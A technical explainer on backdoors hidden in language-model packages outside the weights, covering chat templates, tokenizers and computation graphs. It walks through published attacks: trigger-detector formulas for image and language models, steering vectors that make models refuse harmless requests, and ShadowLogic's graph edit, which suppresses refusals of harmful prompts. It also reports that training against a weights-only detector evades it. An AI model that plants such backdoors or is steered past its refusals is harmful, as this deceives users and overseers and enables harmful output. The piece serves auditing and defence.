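# Architectural backdoors and tampering with tokenizers, chat templates and model code

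## What a model package contains besides its weights

An open-weight language model is one that its publisher releases for others to download and run on their own machines. Most of the download consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, stored in arrays called tensors. The software that runs the model also needs a computation graph, the ordered set of operations that uses the weights to turn an input into an output. It needs a tokenizer, which converts text into integers and back, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model takes as input. The download also includes configuration files, and some models come with their own Python code, which the loading library runs. A *model package* is everything that people distribute and load together as "the model".

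An attacker can change how a model behaves by altering another part of the package, without changing any weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that security work has dealt almost exclusively with the weights.

### From a message to an answer

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public platform for open models, follows a short conversation through these parts in its guide *Chat templates*. The conversation starts as a list of entries, each with a role and content. The system entry is an instruction to the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user entry is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

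The chat template runs first. It puts a role marker before the system instruction and an end marker after it, does the same for the user's question, and then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may keep writing the user's question instead of replying, because it only continues sequences. The tokenizer then splits the formatted text into tokens (words, fragments of words, markers) and replaces each with its integer ID.

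The computation graph takes these IDs and uses the weights to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampler picks one token based on those probabilities and a few settings. The software appends that token to the sequence and runs the graph again, repeating until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a limit, which is 128 new tokens in Hugging Face's example. The tokenizer then converts the new IDs back into text, which in the example is a reply in pirate dialect that the answer is none.

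The whole path fits in one line:

output = decode(F(encode(T(m))))

Here m is the list of messages, T is the chat template, encode and decode are the two directions of the tokenizer, and F is the loop that generates new token IDs. F depends on the graph G, the weights θ, the sampler settings and the token that ends generation. Two packages with the same θ are guaranteed to give the same output for every m only if they also have the same T, encode, decode, G, sampler settings and end token, and their samplers draw the same random numbers.

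If someone swaps two entries in the table the tokenizer uses to decode token IDs, the model computes exactly the same probabilities and picks the same IDs, but the user reads a different word. An edit to the chat template instead changes the text before the model receives it. The template has a large effect even without an attacker. In its guide, Hugging Face compares two chat models that both descend from Mistral-7B but expect different role markers, and warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong markers.

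### Where each part sits

Three ways of packaging a model are common, and they put the parts in different places.

| Part | Safetensors repository | GGUF file | ONNX file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `.safetensors` files | tensor data after the metadata | initializers, or external data files |
| Computation graph | code in the loading library, which `config.json` selects, or Python files in the repository | code in the inference engine, which `general.architecture` selects | nodes inside the file |
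| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and related files | metadata keys that begin with `tokenizer.` | usually separate files |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` or a JSON file | `tokenizer.chat_template` | usually separate files |
| Sampler settings | `generation_config.json` | `general.sampling.sequence` and related keys | usually separate files |

A safetensors repository is a directory that holds the weights file and other files, such as the chat template. According to the Safetensors documentation, the weights file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and may also contain a free-form map of text entries. The raw numbers follow. Since the format allows only numerical tensor data, loading such a file cannot run code, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. That guarantee covers only the weights file.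 The chat template is text that users can open and edit, according to Hugging Face. It may be in `chat_template.jinja`, in `chat_template.json` or inside `tokenizer_config.json`, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, so anyone who inspects a repository has to find the copy that the loading software will use.

GGUF puts nearly everything into one file. Its specification, published by the ggml software library that uses the format, describes a short header, a list of named metadata values and then the tensors. The metadata include the vocabulary, the special tokens, the chat template and dozens of numbers about the architecture. The file does not include the computation graph, which the specification mentions only as a future extension. Instead, the file names the architecture with a string such as `llama` under `general.architecture`, and the inference engine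 (the program that loads and runs the model) supplies its own implementation.

A file in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format contains the model's computation graph as a sorted list of nodes, each of which calls an operator on the outputs of earlier nodes. The weights are stored as "initializers", named tensors that the nodes refer to. Protocol Buffers, the underlying storage system, limits a file to two gigabytes, according to mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*. A model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so its weights must be stored in external files. The ONNX specification defines no fields for a tokenizer or chat template, though it allows arbitrary text entries in the metadata.

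How to check a part of a model package depends on whether it is data or a program. Weights, vocabulary lists and special-token numbers are data, and comparing them with a trusted original shows whether they have changed. A chat template is a program written in Jinja, a templating language with loops, conditions and assignments. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Python files in a repository are also programs, and they can do far more than a template can. An ONNX graph is a program too, but the specification limits it to computing outputs from inputs without side effects.

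Some entries that look like plain data select which code runs. The string under `general.architecture` selects one of the engine's implementations, `tokenizer.ggml.model` selects the tokenization method, and the operator name in an ONNX node selects a routine in the runtime. A correct value does not guarantee correct behavior, because the code it selects is outside the package. ONNX lets a package define a function from simpler operators and lets the runtime substitute a different implementation under the same name. Chat templates also depend on outside code, so two machines can process the same file with different code. NobodyWho, which makes an inference library, lists separate Jinja interpreters in Hugging Face's Transformers, in the engine llama.cpp and in its own product. An older function in llama.cpp doesn't run Jinja and instead applies one of a few formats from its C++ source code.

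The computation also uses numbers stored in the metadata rather than in tensors. In GGUF, these include the base frequency of the position encoding and a small constant in the normalization layers. Changing these values changes F even if every tensor stays the same.

### Backdoors and the comparison of weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a simple backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but it agrees with the user's suggestion when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question. In a working backdoor of this sort,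 the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload takes effect, is close to 100 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged at about 88 per cent, so someone who tests the model without the phrase sees nothing wrong.

Khilar's backdoor is in the weights, and many checks assume that any backdoor would be there. Weight comparison, the most direct of these checks, compares the tensors of a distributed model with those of the model it is presented as. It matches tensors by name, then compares their shapes, number types and values. This requires a reference copy, which is a copy of the component from the original publisher that the person checking trusts.

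An engineer must decide whether to deploy a repackaged chat model with eight billion parameters from a redistributor, a third party that converts, compresses or repackages models and publishes the results. This redistributor kept the publisher's numerical precision, so the engineer can compare each tensor directly with the original, and finds that they all match exactly.

This result rules out fine-tuning, direct edits to the tensors and damage in transit for θ, relative to the reference copy. If the publisher's own weights contain a backdoor, the repackaged weights contain it too. The result does not cover T, encode, decode, G or the sampler settings, which the engineer has not yet examined.

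Exact equality is also harder to find than the example suggests. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte changes. Digests are quicker to compare than tensors, but they can differ even when the tensors are identical, because a safetensors header may contain other text or extra padding. Converting a model to GGUF may rearrange its tensors. Most GGUF files are also made to shrink the model, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, changes the values. Under the GGUF specification, tensor data should be close or identical to the original, and any deviations should be recorded in the metadata or the architecture definition. To check a quantized file, the engineer would have to either repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings or accept differences up to the size of the rounding error, which would leave room for a small deliberate change.

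### Reading a trigger out of the weights

If the tensors had differed, the engineer would want to know whether the difference conceals a trigger. Khilar's study shows how far the engineer could determine this from the weights alone. Its method doesn't run the suspect model at all, whereas earlier methods for recovering triggers run it on many inputs.

It starts from the difference ΔW between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector x(k) by which that token reaches a given layer, which Khilar measures by running the trusted base model. Multiplying ΔW by x(k) gives the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response to that token, and the length of the result is the token's raw score:

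σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the layer's input

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for one particular token, its σ should stand out. In practice the raw ranking is almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and converts σ into a standard score:

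z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score among the clean pairs. The method keeps each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that consists of letters and has at least three of them. For the "Quartz ledger:" model it returned "ledger", first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar settled on the statistic before composing the trigger phrases for the main test. The statistic identified a genuine trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This is a good result for a method that runs nothing suspicious and needs no examples of poisoned models, and an auditor can use one recovered word to start guessing the rest of the phrase.

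The method needs a trusted base model, about five clean fine-tunes of it and a difference in weights to measure. Khilar's rule discards any group of matrices that fine-tuning left exactly unchanged, because the statistic has no meaning there. In the engineer's case, with the publisher's model as the base, the rule would discard every group and leave nothing to rank, whatever the template or the graph contained.

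The engineer could instead use the method to check the publisher, by comparing the chat model with the base model from which the publisher trained it. There is little evidence that this works at eight billion parameters. Khilar tested no model above half a billion, used one synthetic task, and cites another weights-only detector whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to evade it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method went from recovering both backdoors to recovering neither at every penalty strength, and the attack still succeeded every time. That test used only two trigger phrases and one training run for each setting.

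### Who can alter a package

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates attackers by what they can access. A supply-chain adversary can tamper with model files, tokenizers and software packages, while an insider or operator has privileged access to model versions and deployment settings. The survey lists tokenizer manipulation, unsafe model code and tampered weights among the weaknesses of the packaging stage.

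Whether an engineer can detect tampering by comparing a package with the publisher's reference copy depends on what the attacker controls. A malicious publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's account, controls both the package and the reference copy, so the comparison finds no difference. Someone with write access to a download cache or build system can replace a file after the engineer has checked it, so the check may no longer describe the current package. A redistributor can edit every file before passing the package on to users but cannot change the publisher's originals. Comparison is most useful in this last case, provided that it covers every part of the package.

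Model developers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers and small firms produce the compressed, or quantized, versions that many people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in roughly 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. GGUF made up about 89.5 per cent of the quantized models there. These figures measure exposure, not how many files have been tampered with. Organisations also edit templates for ordinary reasons, such as adding their own instructions.

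The same researchers, who planted working backdoors by editing only templates, assumed an attacker who could publish a file but had no access to training or to the victim's servers. They write a package as (θ, T), its weights and template, and the attacker releases (θ, T′). Users have little way to tell the two apart. They tend to treat high download counts as a sign of safety, and GGUF files circulate without signatures. The format has metadata fields for the original source and the person who quantized the model, but these are plain text that whoever writes the file fills in.

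## How an architecture can hold a backdoor that training never put there

An architectural backdoor is built from the operations and connections in a model's computation graph, not from its learned weights. Checking that every tensor matches the publisher's copy therefore does not verify that the graph is safe. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and tested it on image classifiers. The attacker in the paper edits a network's definition using standard components, such as pooling layers and activation functions, and the backdoor has to work with whatever weights the user later trains.

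In this design, a detector made of fixed operations computes a large number when the trigger is in the input and a number near zero when it isn't. A path carries that number around the learned layers and back into the network, where a large number disturbs or overrides what those layers have computed.

### The path through AlexNet

The researchers explain the design using AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which they adapted to 32-by-32-pixel images. AlexNet's convolutional layers extract visual features, and its fully connected layers then turn those features into a score for each class. Between these two sets of layers, a pooling layer, which has no weights, averages the features down to a six-by-six grid.

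The attacker modifies the pooling layer and connects it to the original image. The layer still averages the features, but it also runs the detector on the image, shrinks the result to the same grid and adds it to the features. The network behaves normally without the trigger because the layer adds roughly zero. When the trigger is present, the layer adds a very large number, and the fully connected layers compute class scores from corrupted features.

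The extra connection has to start at the image because, after several convolutional layers, the trigger's effect on the features depends on the weights, and the attacker doesn't know what weights the user will train.

### The detector on a small patch

The first detector responds to a three-by-three square of white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white. The detector replaces each value p with (e^(βp) − δ)^α, where β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10, which gives a large number for white pixels and a small one for most others. It then replaces each result with the lowest one in the surrounding three-by-three region, so a large number remains only where all nine pixels are white. Finally, it keeps the highest value across the three colour channels.

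White areas also occur in ordinary pictures, so this detector can respond when nobody has added a trigger. The improved version responds only where black and white pixels occur in the same region:

A = avgpool((e^(β·img) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−β·img) − δ)^α)

Here img is the image and avgpool averages over a three-by-three region. The first factor is large if the region contains white pixels. The second factor uses the negative of the image, so it is large if the region contains black pixels. The paper prints the exponent α outside the brackets of avgpool, which could also mean that the averaging comes first. But the formula only works if each pixel is raised to the power before pooling, as in the white-square detector.

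Take a grey-scale checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, and the same values of β, δ and α. Each white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or about 224.36, to the first average, and each black pixel contributes (1/e − 1)^10, or about 0.01. The first average is therefore (5 × 224.36 + 4 × 0.01) / 9, or about 124.65. In the second average black and white change places, which gives (4 × 224.36 + 5 × 0.01) / 9, or about 99.72. Multiplying the two gives about 12,430. The same arithmetic for other patches gives very different results:

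| Patch of nine pixels | First average | Second average | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, five white and four black | 124.65 | 99.72 | about 12,430 |
| All white | 224.36 | 0.01 | about 2.3 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard at half contrast (0.5 and −0.5) | 0.0074 | 0.0059 | about 0.00004 |
| Sharp edge, six white and three black | 149.58 | 74.79 | about 11,190 |

The tenth power makes the detector respond almost only to pixels at the extremes of the range. Halving the contrast of the checkerboard reduces A by a factor of almost 300 million. Averaging discards the positions of the pixels, so a sharp edge between pure black and pure white scores nearly as high as the checkerboard, as the last row shows. The detector therefore doesn't recognise the pattern itself, but it is still useful to an attacker because such edges are uncommon in photographs.

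On AlexNet, the checkerboard version was more accurate on clean inputs than the white-square version, and adding the trigger reduced its accuracy to chance.

### Why retraining leaves it in place

If a user replaces all of the attacker's weights with random values and retrains the network on new data, an ordinary backdoor disappears because it consists of particular weight values. An architectural backdoor remains because the user has kept the computation graph, and the part of the graph that detects the trigger has no weights to reset.

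Training could still teach the other layers to compensate for the backdoor, but only if the backdoor causes errors on the training images, because training adjusts weights to reduce those errors. A detector that stays near zero on those images causes almost none. If the detector often fires by accident, training can counteract it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that in some constructions the network learned to disable the backdoor, for example by computing a copy of the detector's output and subtracting it.

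They used VGG-11, another convolutional network, to compare their attack with two that alter weights. In BadNets, the attacker adds images containing the trigger to the training data, and in Handcrafted, the attacker edits a trained model's weights directly. The trigger was always a three-by-three checkerboard in the bottom left corner of the image.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before retraining | Triggered accuracy before retraining | Effect of the trigger after retraining from scratch |
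|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | Baseline |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | No greater than the baseline |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% | No greater than the baseline |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Accuracy falls to chance |

The accuracies before retraining are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, where random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. They come from the best of 50 models per attack, chosen from those with at least 75 per cent clean accuracy. An attacker can select a model the same way before publishing it, but the figures don't show how well a typical attempt would work.

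The researchers confirmed that each backdoor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, then reset the weights and retrained the networks on photographs of 12 celebrities from the IMDB-WIKI dataset. The architectural backdoor's trigger still reduced accuracy to chance. The paper plots the retrained accuracies and describes the reduction as eightfold in one passage and tenfold in another. In one set of examples, the trigger made the retrained network classify photographs of four actors as Will Smith, each with 100 per cent confidence. The backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with 50 training runs for each attack and dataset.

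Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers took a classifier trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor kept working.

The backdoored network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.2 percentage points below that of the unmodified network, and the celebrity classifier also lost some accuracy. A user who had trained a clean version of the same network might notice the difference, but someone who had only the attacker's version would probably assume the lower accuracy was normal for the architecture.

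### What the construction needs

Bober-Irizar and colleagues list three conditions, and the evidence for each comes partly from designs that failed.

The detector needs a direct connection to the input, and its signal needs a route to the output. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues report that detectors placed on intermediate features fail consistently. Retraining can reorder the convolutional filters even when the data are the same, so a fixed detector at that point may receive different features each time. The 2022 version of the paper also required that no learnable weights on the route could cancel the signal, although its own AlexNet design doesn't strictly meet this requirement because fully connected layers follow the modified pooling layer. The 2023 conference version relaxed the requirement to allow learned layers after the detector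 if the detector rarely fires during training.

The second condition is that the detector should work with any weights. To test whether they needed a hand-built detector, the researchers modified DARTS, an algorithm that searches for good network architectures, to favour those that performed worse when the trigger was present. On handwritten digits, it found architectures where the trigger had a measurable effect, but the effect was too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes through the data. The only backdoors from this search that survived used triggers outside the normal range of the data, such as negative pixel values where real images have only positive ones. The researchers suspect that DARTS searches too narrow a range of architectures to find stronger backdoors.

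To force a particular wrong answer, an attacker also needs an architecture that treats the outputs differently. The final layer of an ordinary classifier treats all classes alike until training gives them different weights, so a signal added before that layer can't reliably favour one class. In 2022 Bober-Irizar and colleagues considered a targeted attack impossible with their design. In the later version, they added the signal to a single output and retrained VGG-11 from scratch, and the attack produced the chosen class every time, whichever class they chose. The unusual output layer is easier for a person to spot, so most of their work uses the untargeted form.

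### Detectors for any trigger

The 2022 detector worked for only one kind of pattern, and it sometimes responded weakly even to images without the trigger. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed both limitations by building detectors from logic gates.

A NAND gate takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. One way to build it from operations without weights is:

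NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

If a and b are both 1, the sum is 0 and so is its sign. If either is 0, the sum is positive and its sign is 1. NAND gates can be combined to compute any logical function, including one that is true only when chosen input values match a chosen pattern. The formula above is one of many ways to make the gate. A random search found 1,067 exact ways with four operations, and 7,709 more with a small error.

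For a larger pattern, a detector can keep only the relevant part of the input, y, and compare it with the trigger t:

d = 1 − max(y − t) − max(t − y)

The result is 1 if y and t are identical and lower if they differ anywhere. In a constant-based detector, the attacker stores the pattern t in the graph as fixed numbers. An operator-based detector computes t while the model runs, so the package never contains a stored copy. Subtracting the input from itself gives 0, and the sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve common in neural networks) equals 0.5 at 0, so adding two such results gives 1. Further operations arrange the zeros and ones into the pattern.

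Langford and colleagues then sharpen the detector and connect it to the output. With f as the original classifier and v as the value that d takes when the trigger is present, their construction is:

d\*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α × (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α

f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d\*(x))

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Let v = 1 and α = 10. When the trigger is present, d = 1, so both factors of d\* are 1 and the classifier's output is multiplied by 0. An input that only partly matches the trigger, with d = 0.5, gives d\* = 0.5^10, or about 0.001, so the output shrinks by about 0.1%. With d = 0, the output doesn't change.

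When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever the weights are, so retraining cannot remove the backdoor. This is a stronger guarantee than the 2022 backdoor had, because that one's survival depended on its detector rarely firing during training. Even training on triggered images would not remove the backdoor here, because multiplying by zero also blocks the gradient, the signal used to update the earlier weights.

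A precise detector also lets an attacker backdoor a model that someone else has trained. The 2022 detector responded slightly to ordinary images, and the network had to adapt to this during training. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, to 92.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the same architecture. Versions with perfect detectors lost no accuracy, and the worst version with a deliberately imperfect detector lost 2.2 percentage points. A redistributor could do the same with a publisher's weights without changing any of them.

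The researchers classify architectural backdoors into 12 types by their detector, signal path and payload. The detector is either operator-based or constant-based. The signal travels on a separate path, through the network's own layers, or partly through each. The payload either forces a chosen output or spoils the result. All 12 types had a 100 per cent attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy. When the researchers trained a backdoored network and a clean one from the same random seed, their final weights were identical bit for bit.

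The main experiments all used the checkerboard trigger, for compatibility with the earlier work, so the claim about arbitrary triggers rests mostly on the backdoors' design rather than on experimental evidence. The backdoors slowed the network by 5.4 per cent in the median case, and one type made it more than a hundred times slower. They added a median of nine lines of code, and developers in a small trial struggled to find such additions.

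Their work also allows the detector to read something other than the input, as long as the attacker knows what it represents without knowing the weights. The final class scores qualify because the task fixes their order. One example in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, reads only these scores and fires on images with features common to three chosen classes. Someone who looks only for extra connections from the input would miss it.

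### What a weight comparison would find

None of these researchers tested weight comparison, but what it would find follows from what each attack adds to the package.

| What the attacker adds | New tensors | Result of a weight comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operations without parameters | None | Every tensor matches |
| Constants stored as tensors | A trigger pattern or mask, for example | Original tensors match; the new ones have no counterpart |
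| A small trained module | The module's weights | Original tensors match; the new ones have no counterpart |

A comparison detects the additions in the last two rows only if it checks the package for tensors that are missing from the reference copy. A script that only looks up each reference name in the package will report a complete match, because all the original tensors are still there. The engineer has to compare the names in both directions and, if the format has changed, account for tensors that the conversion tool legitimately added.

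Which of the first two rows an attack falls into depends partly on the file format. The 2022 detector uses three numbers chosen by the attacker, α, β and δ. If they appear in Python code, the list of tensors doesn't change. An ONNX export of the same network may store them as initializers, which a comparison of initializers can find, or inside the graph's nodes, which it will miss. Likewise, a constant-based detector that uses a whole trigger pattern adds a visible tensor only if the attacker or the export tool stores the pattern as one.

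The attack by Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) belongs in the third row. They insert a tiny neural network, TrojanNet, into a target model without retraining the target or changing its parameters. TrojanNet recognises the trigger, and a further layer combines its output with the target's. Comparing only the original parameters would find no change, although the package now also contains TrojanNet's weights.

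Langford and colleagues describe an example that is harder to classify. Its detector is a second neural network, as in TrojanNet, but the network's weights are constants in the graph, fixed like the numbers in a stored pattern. Whether the weights are constant or trainable doesn't affect a weight comparison, since both kinds add numbers that the reference copy lacks, but it matters when the user retrains. Constants keep their values as long as the training code treats them as constants, whereas a module with ordinary trainable weights loses what it has learned if the user resets all the weights in the package.

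An attacker may not need to add a detector. In *The Dark Side of AutoML* (2023), Pang and colleagues used automated architecture search to find networks that are vulnerable by design, and they report that the vulnerability survives retraining from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had failed at a similar search, but they used one fixed trigger for all images. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Pang and colleagues, uses a separate program to generate a different trigger for each image, which makes the attack more feasible without a hand-built detector. Pang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the architectures contain "shortcuts" that recognise the trigger patterns.

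Such a network has no extra module for an engineer to point to, and all its tensors belong to its ordinary layers. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), architecture search often produces wide, shallow networks with many skip connections, so an unusual layout alone is not a sign of tampering. If the attacker is also the first to publish the architecture, the engineer has no clean original to compare it with.

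## Backdoors written into the computation graph of language models

A backdoor in a language model can check for its trigger exactly, because the model receives text as token IDs, which are whole numbers. The same text produces the same IDs as long as the tokenizer stays the same, so a few arithmetic operations can determine whether a chosen ID is present. A backdoor in an image classifier has to accept a range of values, because resizing and rescaling slightly change the pixel values that reach the model. For example, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI models, set a threshold for each colour when it built a backdoor that responds to red pixels.

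An attacker can add a trigger detector to a finished model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an early example, DeepPayload, which inserts a detector and a payload into the compiled models inside phone apps. It worked on 54 of 116 Android apps.

### A detector for one token ID

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, attack models that combine text with images. They adapted their detector from the work of Langford and colleagues on image classifiers:

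T(x) = max σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|))

Here z is a token ID in the input, τ is the ID of the trigger, and σ is the sigmoid function, which is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. The detector computes the sigmoid for every token in the input and keeps the highest result.

Suppose that the trigger has the ID 5,000 and that the tokenizer turns a prompt into the IDs 312, 4,999, 5,000 and 87.

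| Token ID | Distance from the trigger | Number passed to the sigmoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 4,688 | −468,750 | about 0 |
| 4,999 | 1 | −50 | about 0.0000000000000000000002 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 50 | about 1 |
| 87 | 4,913 | −491,250 | about 0 |

The highest result is about 1, so T is about 1. Without the third token, T would be the tiny number in the second row. No prompt can produce a value in between, because token IDs are whole numbers and a wrong ID differs from the right one by at least 1. The checkerboard detector for images had no such guarantee, and a sharp edge in a photograph could trigger it.

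The detector matches a token ID, and many tokenizers give a word different IDs depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space. A detector for one ID can therefore miss other forms of the same word. The code that Briglia and colleagues published for BLIP, an image-retrieval model, can store several IDs and compare every input token with each.

The attacker also has to choose between a common trigger and a rare one. In two of the experiments, the trigger was "image", a word people often use when they ask about a picture, so ordinary users would set off the backdoor without knowing it. In another experiment, the trigger was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different ID and hardly ever appears in English text.

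### Steering the model once the trigger is found

Between its layers, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A steering vector is a list of the same length that shifts the model towards some behaviour when the software adds it to the hidden states. Briglia and colleagues insert this addition after one layer:

h′ = h + T(x) × s

where h is the original hidden state and s is the steering vector. If T is 0, nothing changes. If T is 1, the next layer receives h + s. When the trigger is absent, T is not exactly 0, but the product is so small that rounding removes it.

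To compute s, the attacker runs the unmodified model on two sets of prompts and averages the hidden states for each:

s = λ × (μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A is the average for prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, μ_B is the average for ordinary prompts, and λ sets the strength. To make a model refuse harmless questions, for example, the attacker fills set A with harmful requests that the model already refuses and set B with harmless requests. The difference between the averages captures how the model represents a request it is about to refuse, and adding this difference to the hidden states of a harmless question makes the model refuse it too. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction in the hidden states largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

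For this task, 32 prompts of each kind were enough, and the attacker didn't need to train anything. Briglia and colleagues paired every prompt with the same black image so that the model would process the prompts as it does real questions about pictures. On one dataset, this raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, to 98.7 per cent, from 64.8 per cent with a vector computed from text alone.

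The vector is a PyTorch buffer, an array that PyTorch saves with the weights but does not update during training. The saved file therefore contains extra tensors, which a weight comparison finds if it looks for tensor names that appear in only one of the two files. A script that checks only the loaded model's trainable parameters will miss them.

### Results on vision-language models

The researchers tried the attack on several kinds of model, with a different goal for each group of tests.

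| Attacker's goal | Model | Trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless questions about images | Qwen3-VL-8B | "image" | 100% on both datasets |
| Refuse harmless questions about images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | "image" | 98.7% and 99.8% |
| Describe harmful images as harmless | Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | "image" | 100% on both datasets |
| Identify other makes of car as BMWs | Qwen3-VL-8B | "car" | 99.1% |
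| Identify other makes of car as BMWs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | "car" | 99.8% |
| Add violence to generated images | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Cyrillic "о" | 27.0% |
| Add violence to generated images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Cyrillic "о" | 52.4% |
| Add violence to generated images | FLUX-1 | Cyrillic "о" | 91.4% |

The refusal tests used 20,559 pairs of images and instructions from one dataset and 5,730 from another. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". For harmful images, they counted answers that began with "No". For cars, they used 7,517 pictures of other makes and counted answers that named BMW instead of the true make. These simple rules suit the behaviours, which are easy to recognise in text. The violence figures are less certain because another model classified the images by answering yes or no. The prompts were ordinary captions from the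 COCO dataset, and the unmodified generators produced almost no images from them that this model classified as violent.

The attacker has to choose the strength λ carefully. In the car test on LLaVA-1.5, success fell from 99.8 per cent at a strength of 2 to 88.1 per cent at 3 and zero at 4, because the stronger vectors damaged the model's ability to write an answer. Qwen3-VL named BMW every time at a strength of 4, but its text became incoherent.

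The researchers tried to change which photographs BLIP ranked highest in a search. The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2 to 65.1 per cent for one set of queries. However, the correct image came first in 11.7 per cent of searches, down from 34.8 per cent, so a user might notice that something was wrong.

Without the trigger, accuracy on questions about images was the same as for the unmodified models. The formula makes this almost certain.

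### ShadowLogic

In October 2024, HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic, a technique that edits the computation graph in a saved model file. The company first demonstrated it on ONNX versions of two image models and of Phi-3 mini, a small language model from Microsoft. When a prompt to the altered Phi-3 contained the word "ShadowLogic", the model produced a fixed sentence the attacker had chosen. HiddenLayer showed this in a video and gave no success rate.

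The Phi-3 detector compares every token of the trigger phrase with every token of the input, then checks that each trigger token has at least one match. The backdoor therefore activates even if the trigger tokens are out of order or scattered through the prompt.

A backdoor in a language model also has to keep a record of the trigger between runs of the graph, which a backdoor in an image classifier does not. The software runs the graph once for every new token and stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. After the first run, the graph receives only the newest token, so the trigger is no longer in the input. The altered graph therefore writes a marker into the cache when it finds the trigger and checks for it on every later run.

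Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used the technique to stop two models from refusing harmful requests. The models were Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers wrote 100 harmful prompts that the models clearly refused and generated 100 harmless ones with GPT-4o. They then averaged the hidden states for each set, found the layer where the two averages were farthest apart, and computed:

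v = α × (μ_harmless − μ_harmful) / ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖

The division scales the difference to length 1, and α, usually between 1 and 3, sets the strength. This vector points away from refusal, whereas the refusal vector of Briglia and colleagues points towards it.

Schulz and colleagues' introduction describes the payload as adding the vector to the hidden states. Their step-by-step procedure instead multiplies the outputs of the normalization layers by the vector and subtracts the product. This resembles a known method for removing the part of a hidden state that lies along the refusal direction. In both descriptions, the change applies only when the graph has found the trigger in the input or the marker in the cache. The researchers also disguised this condition as ordinary model arithmetic.

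Schulz and colleagues measured the effect on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The success rate was zero for the unmodified models. With the backdoor, it was 62 per cent for Phi-3 and 70 per cent for Llama 3.2. Their results section does not give the number of requests or the rule for judging an answer a success. The rule can make a large difference, because a model that no longer refuses may still give a vague or useless answer.

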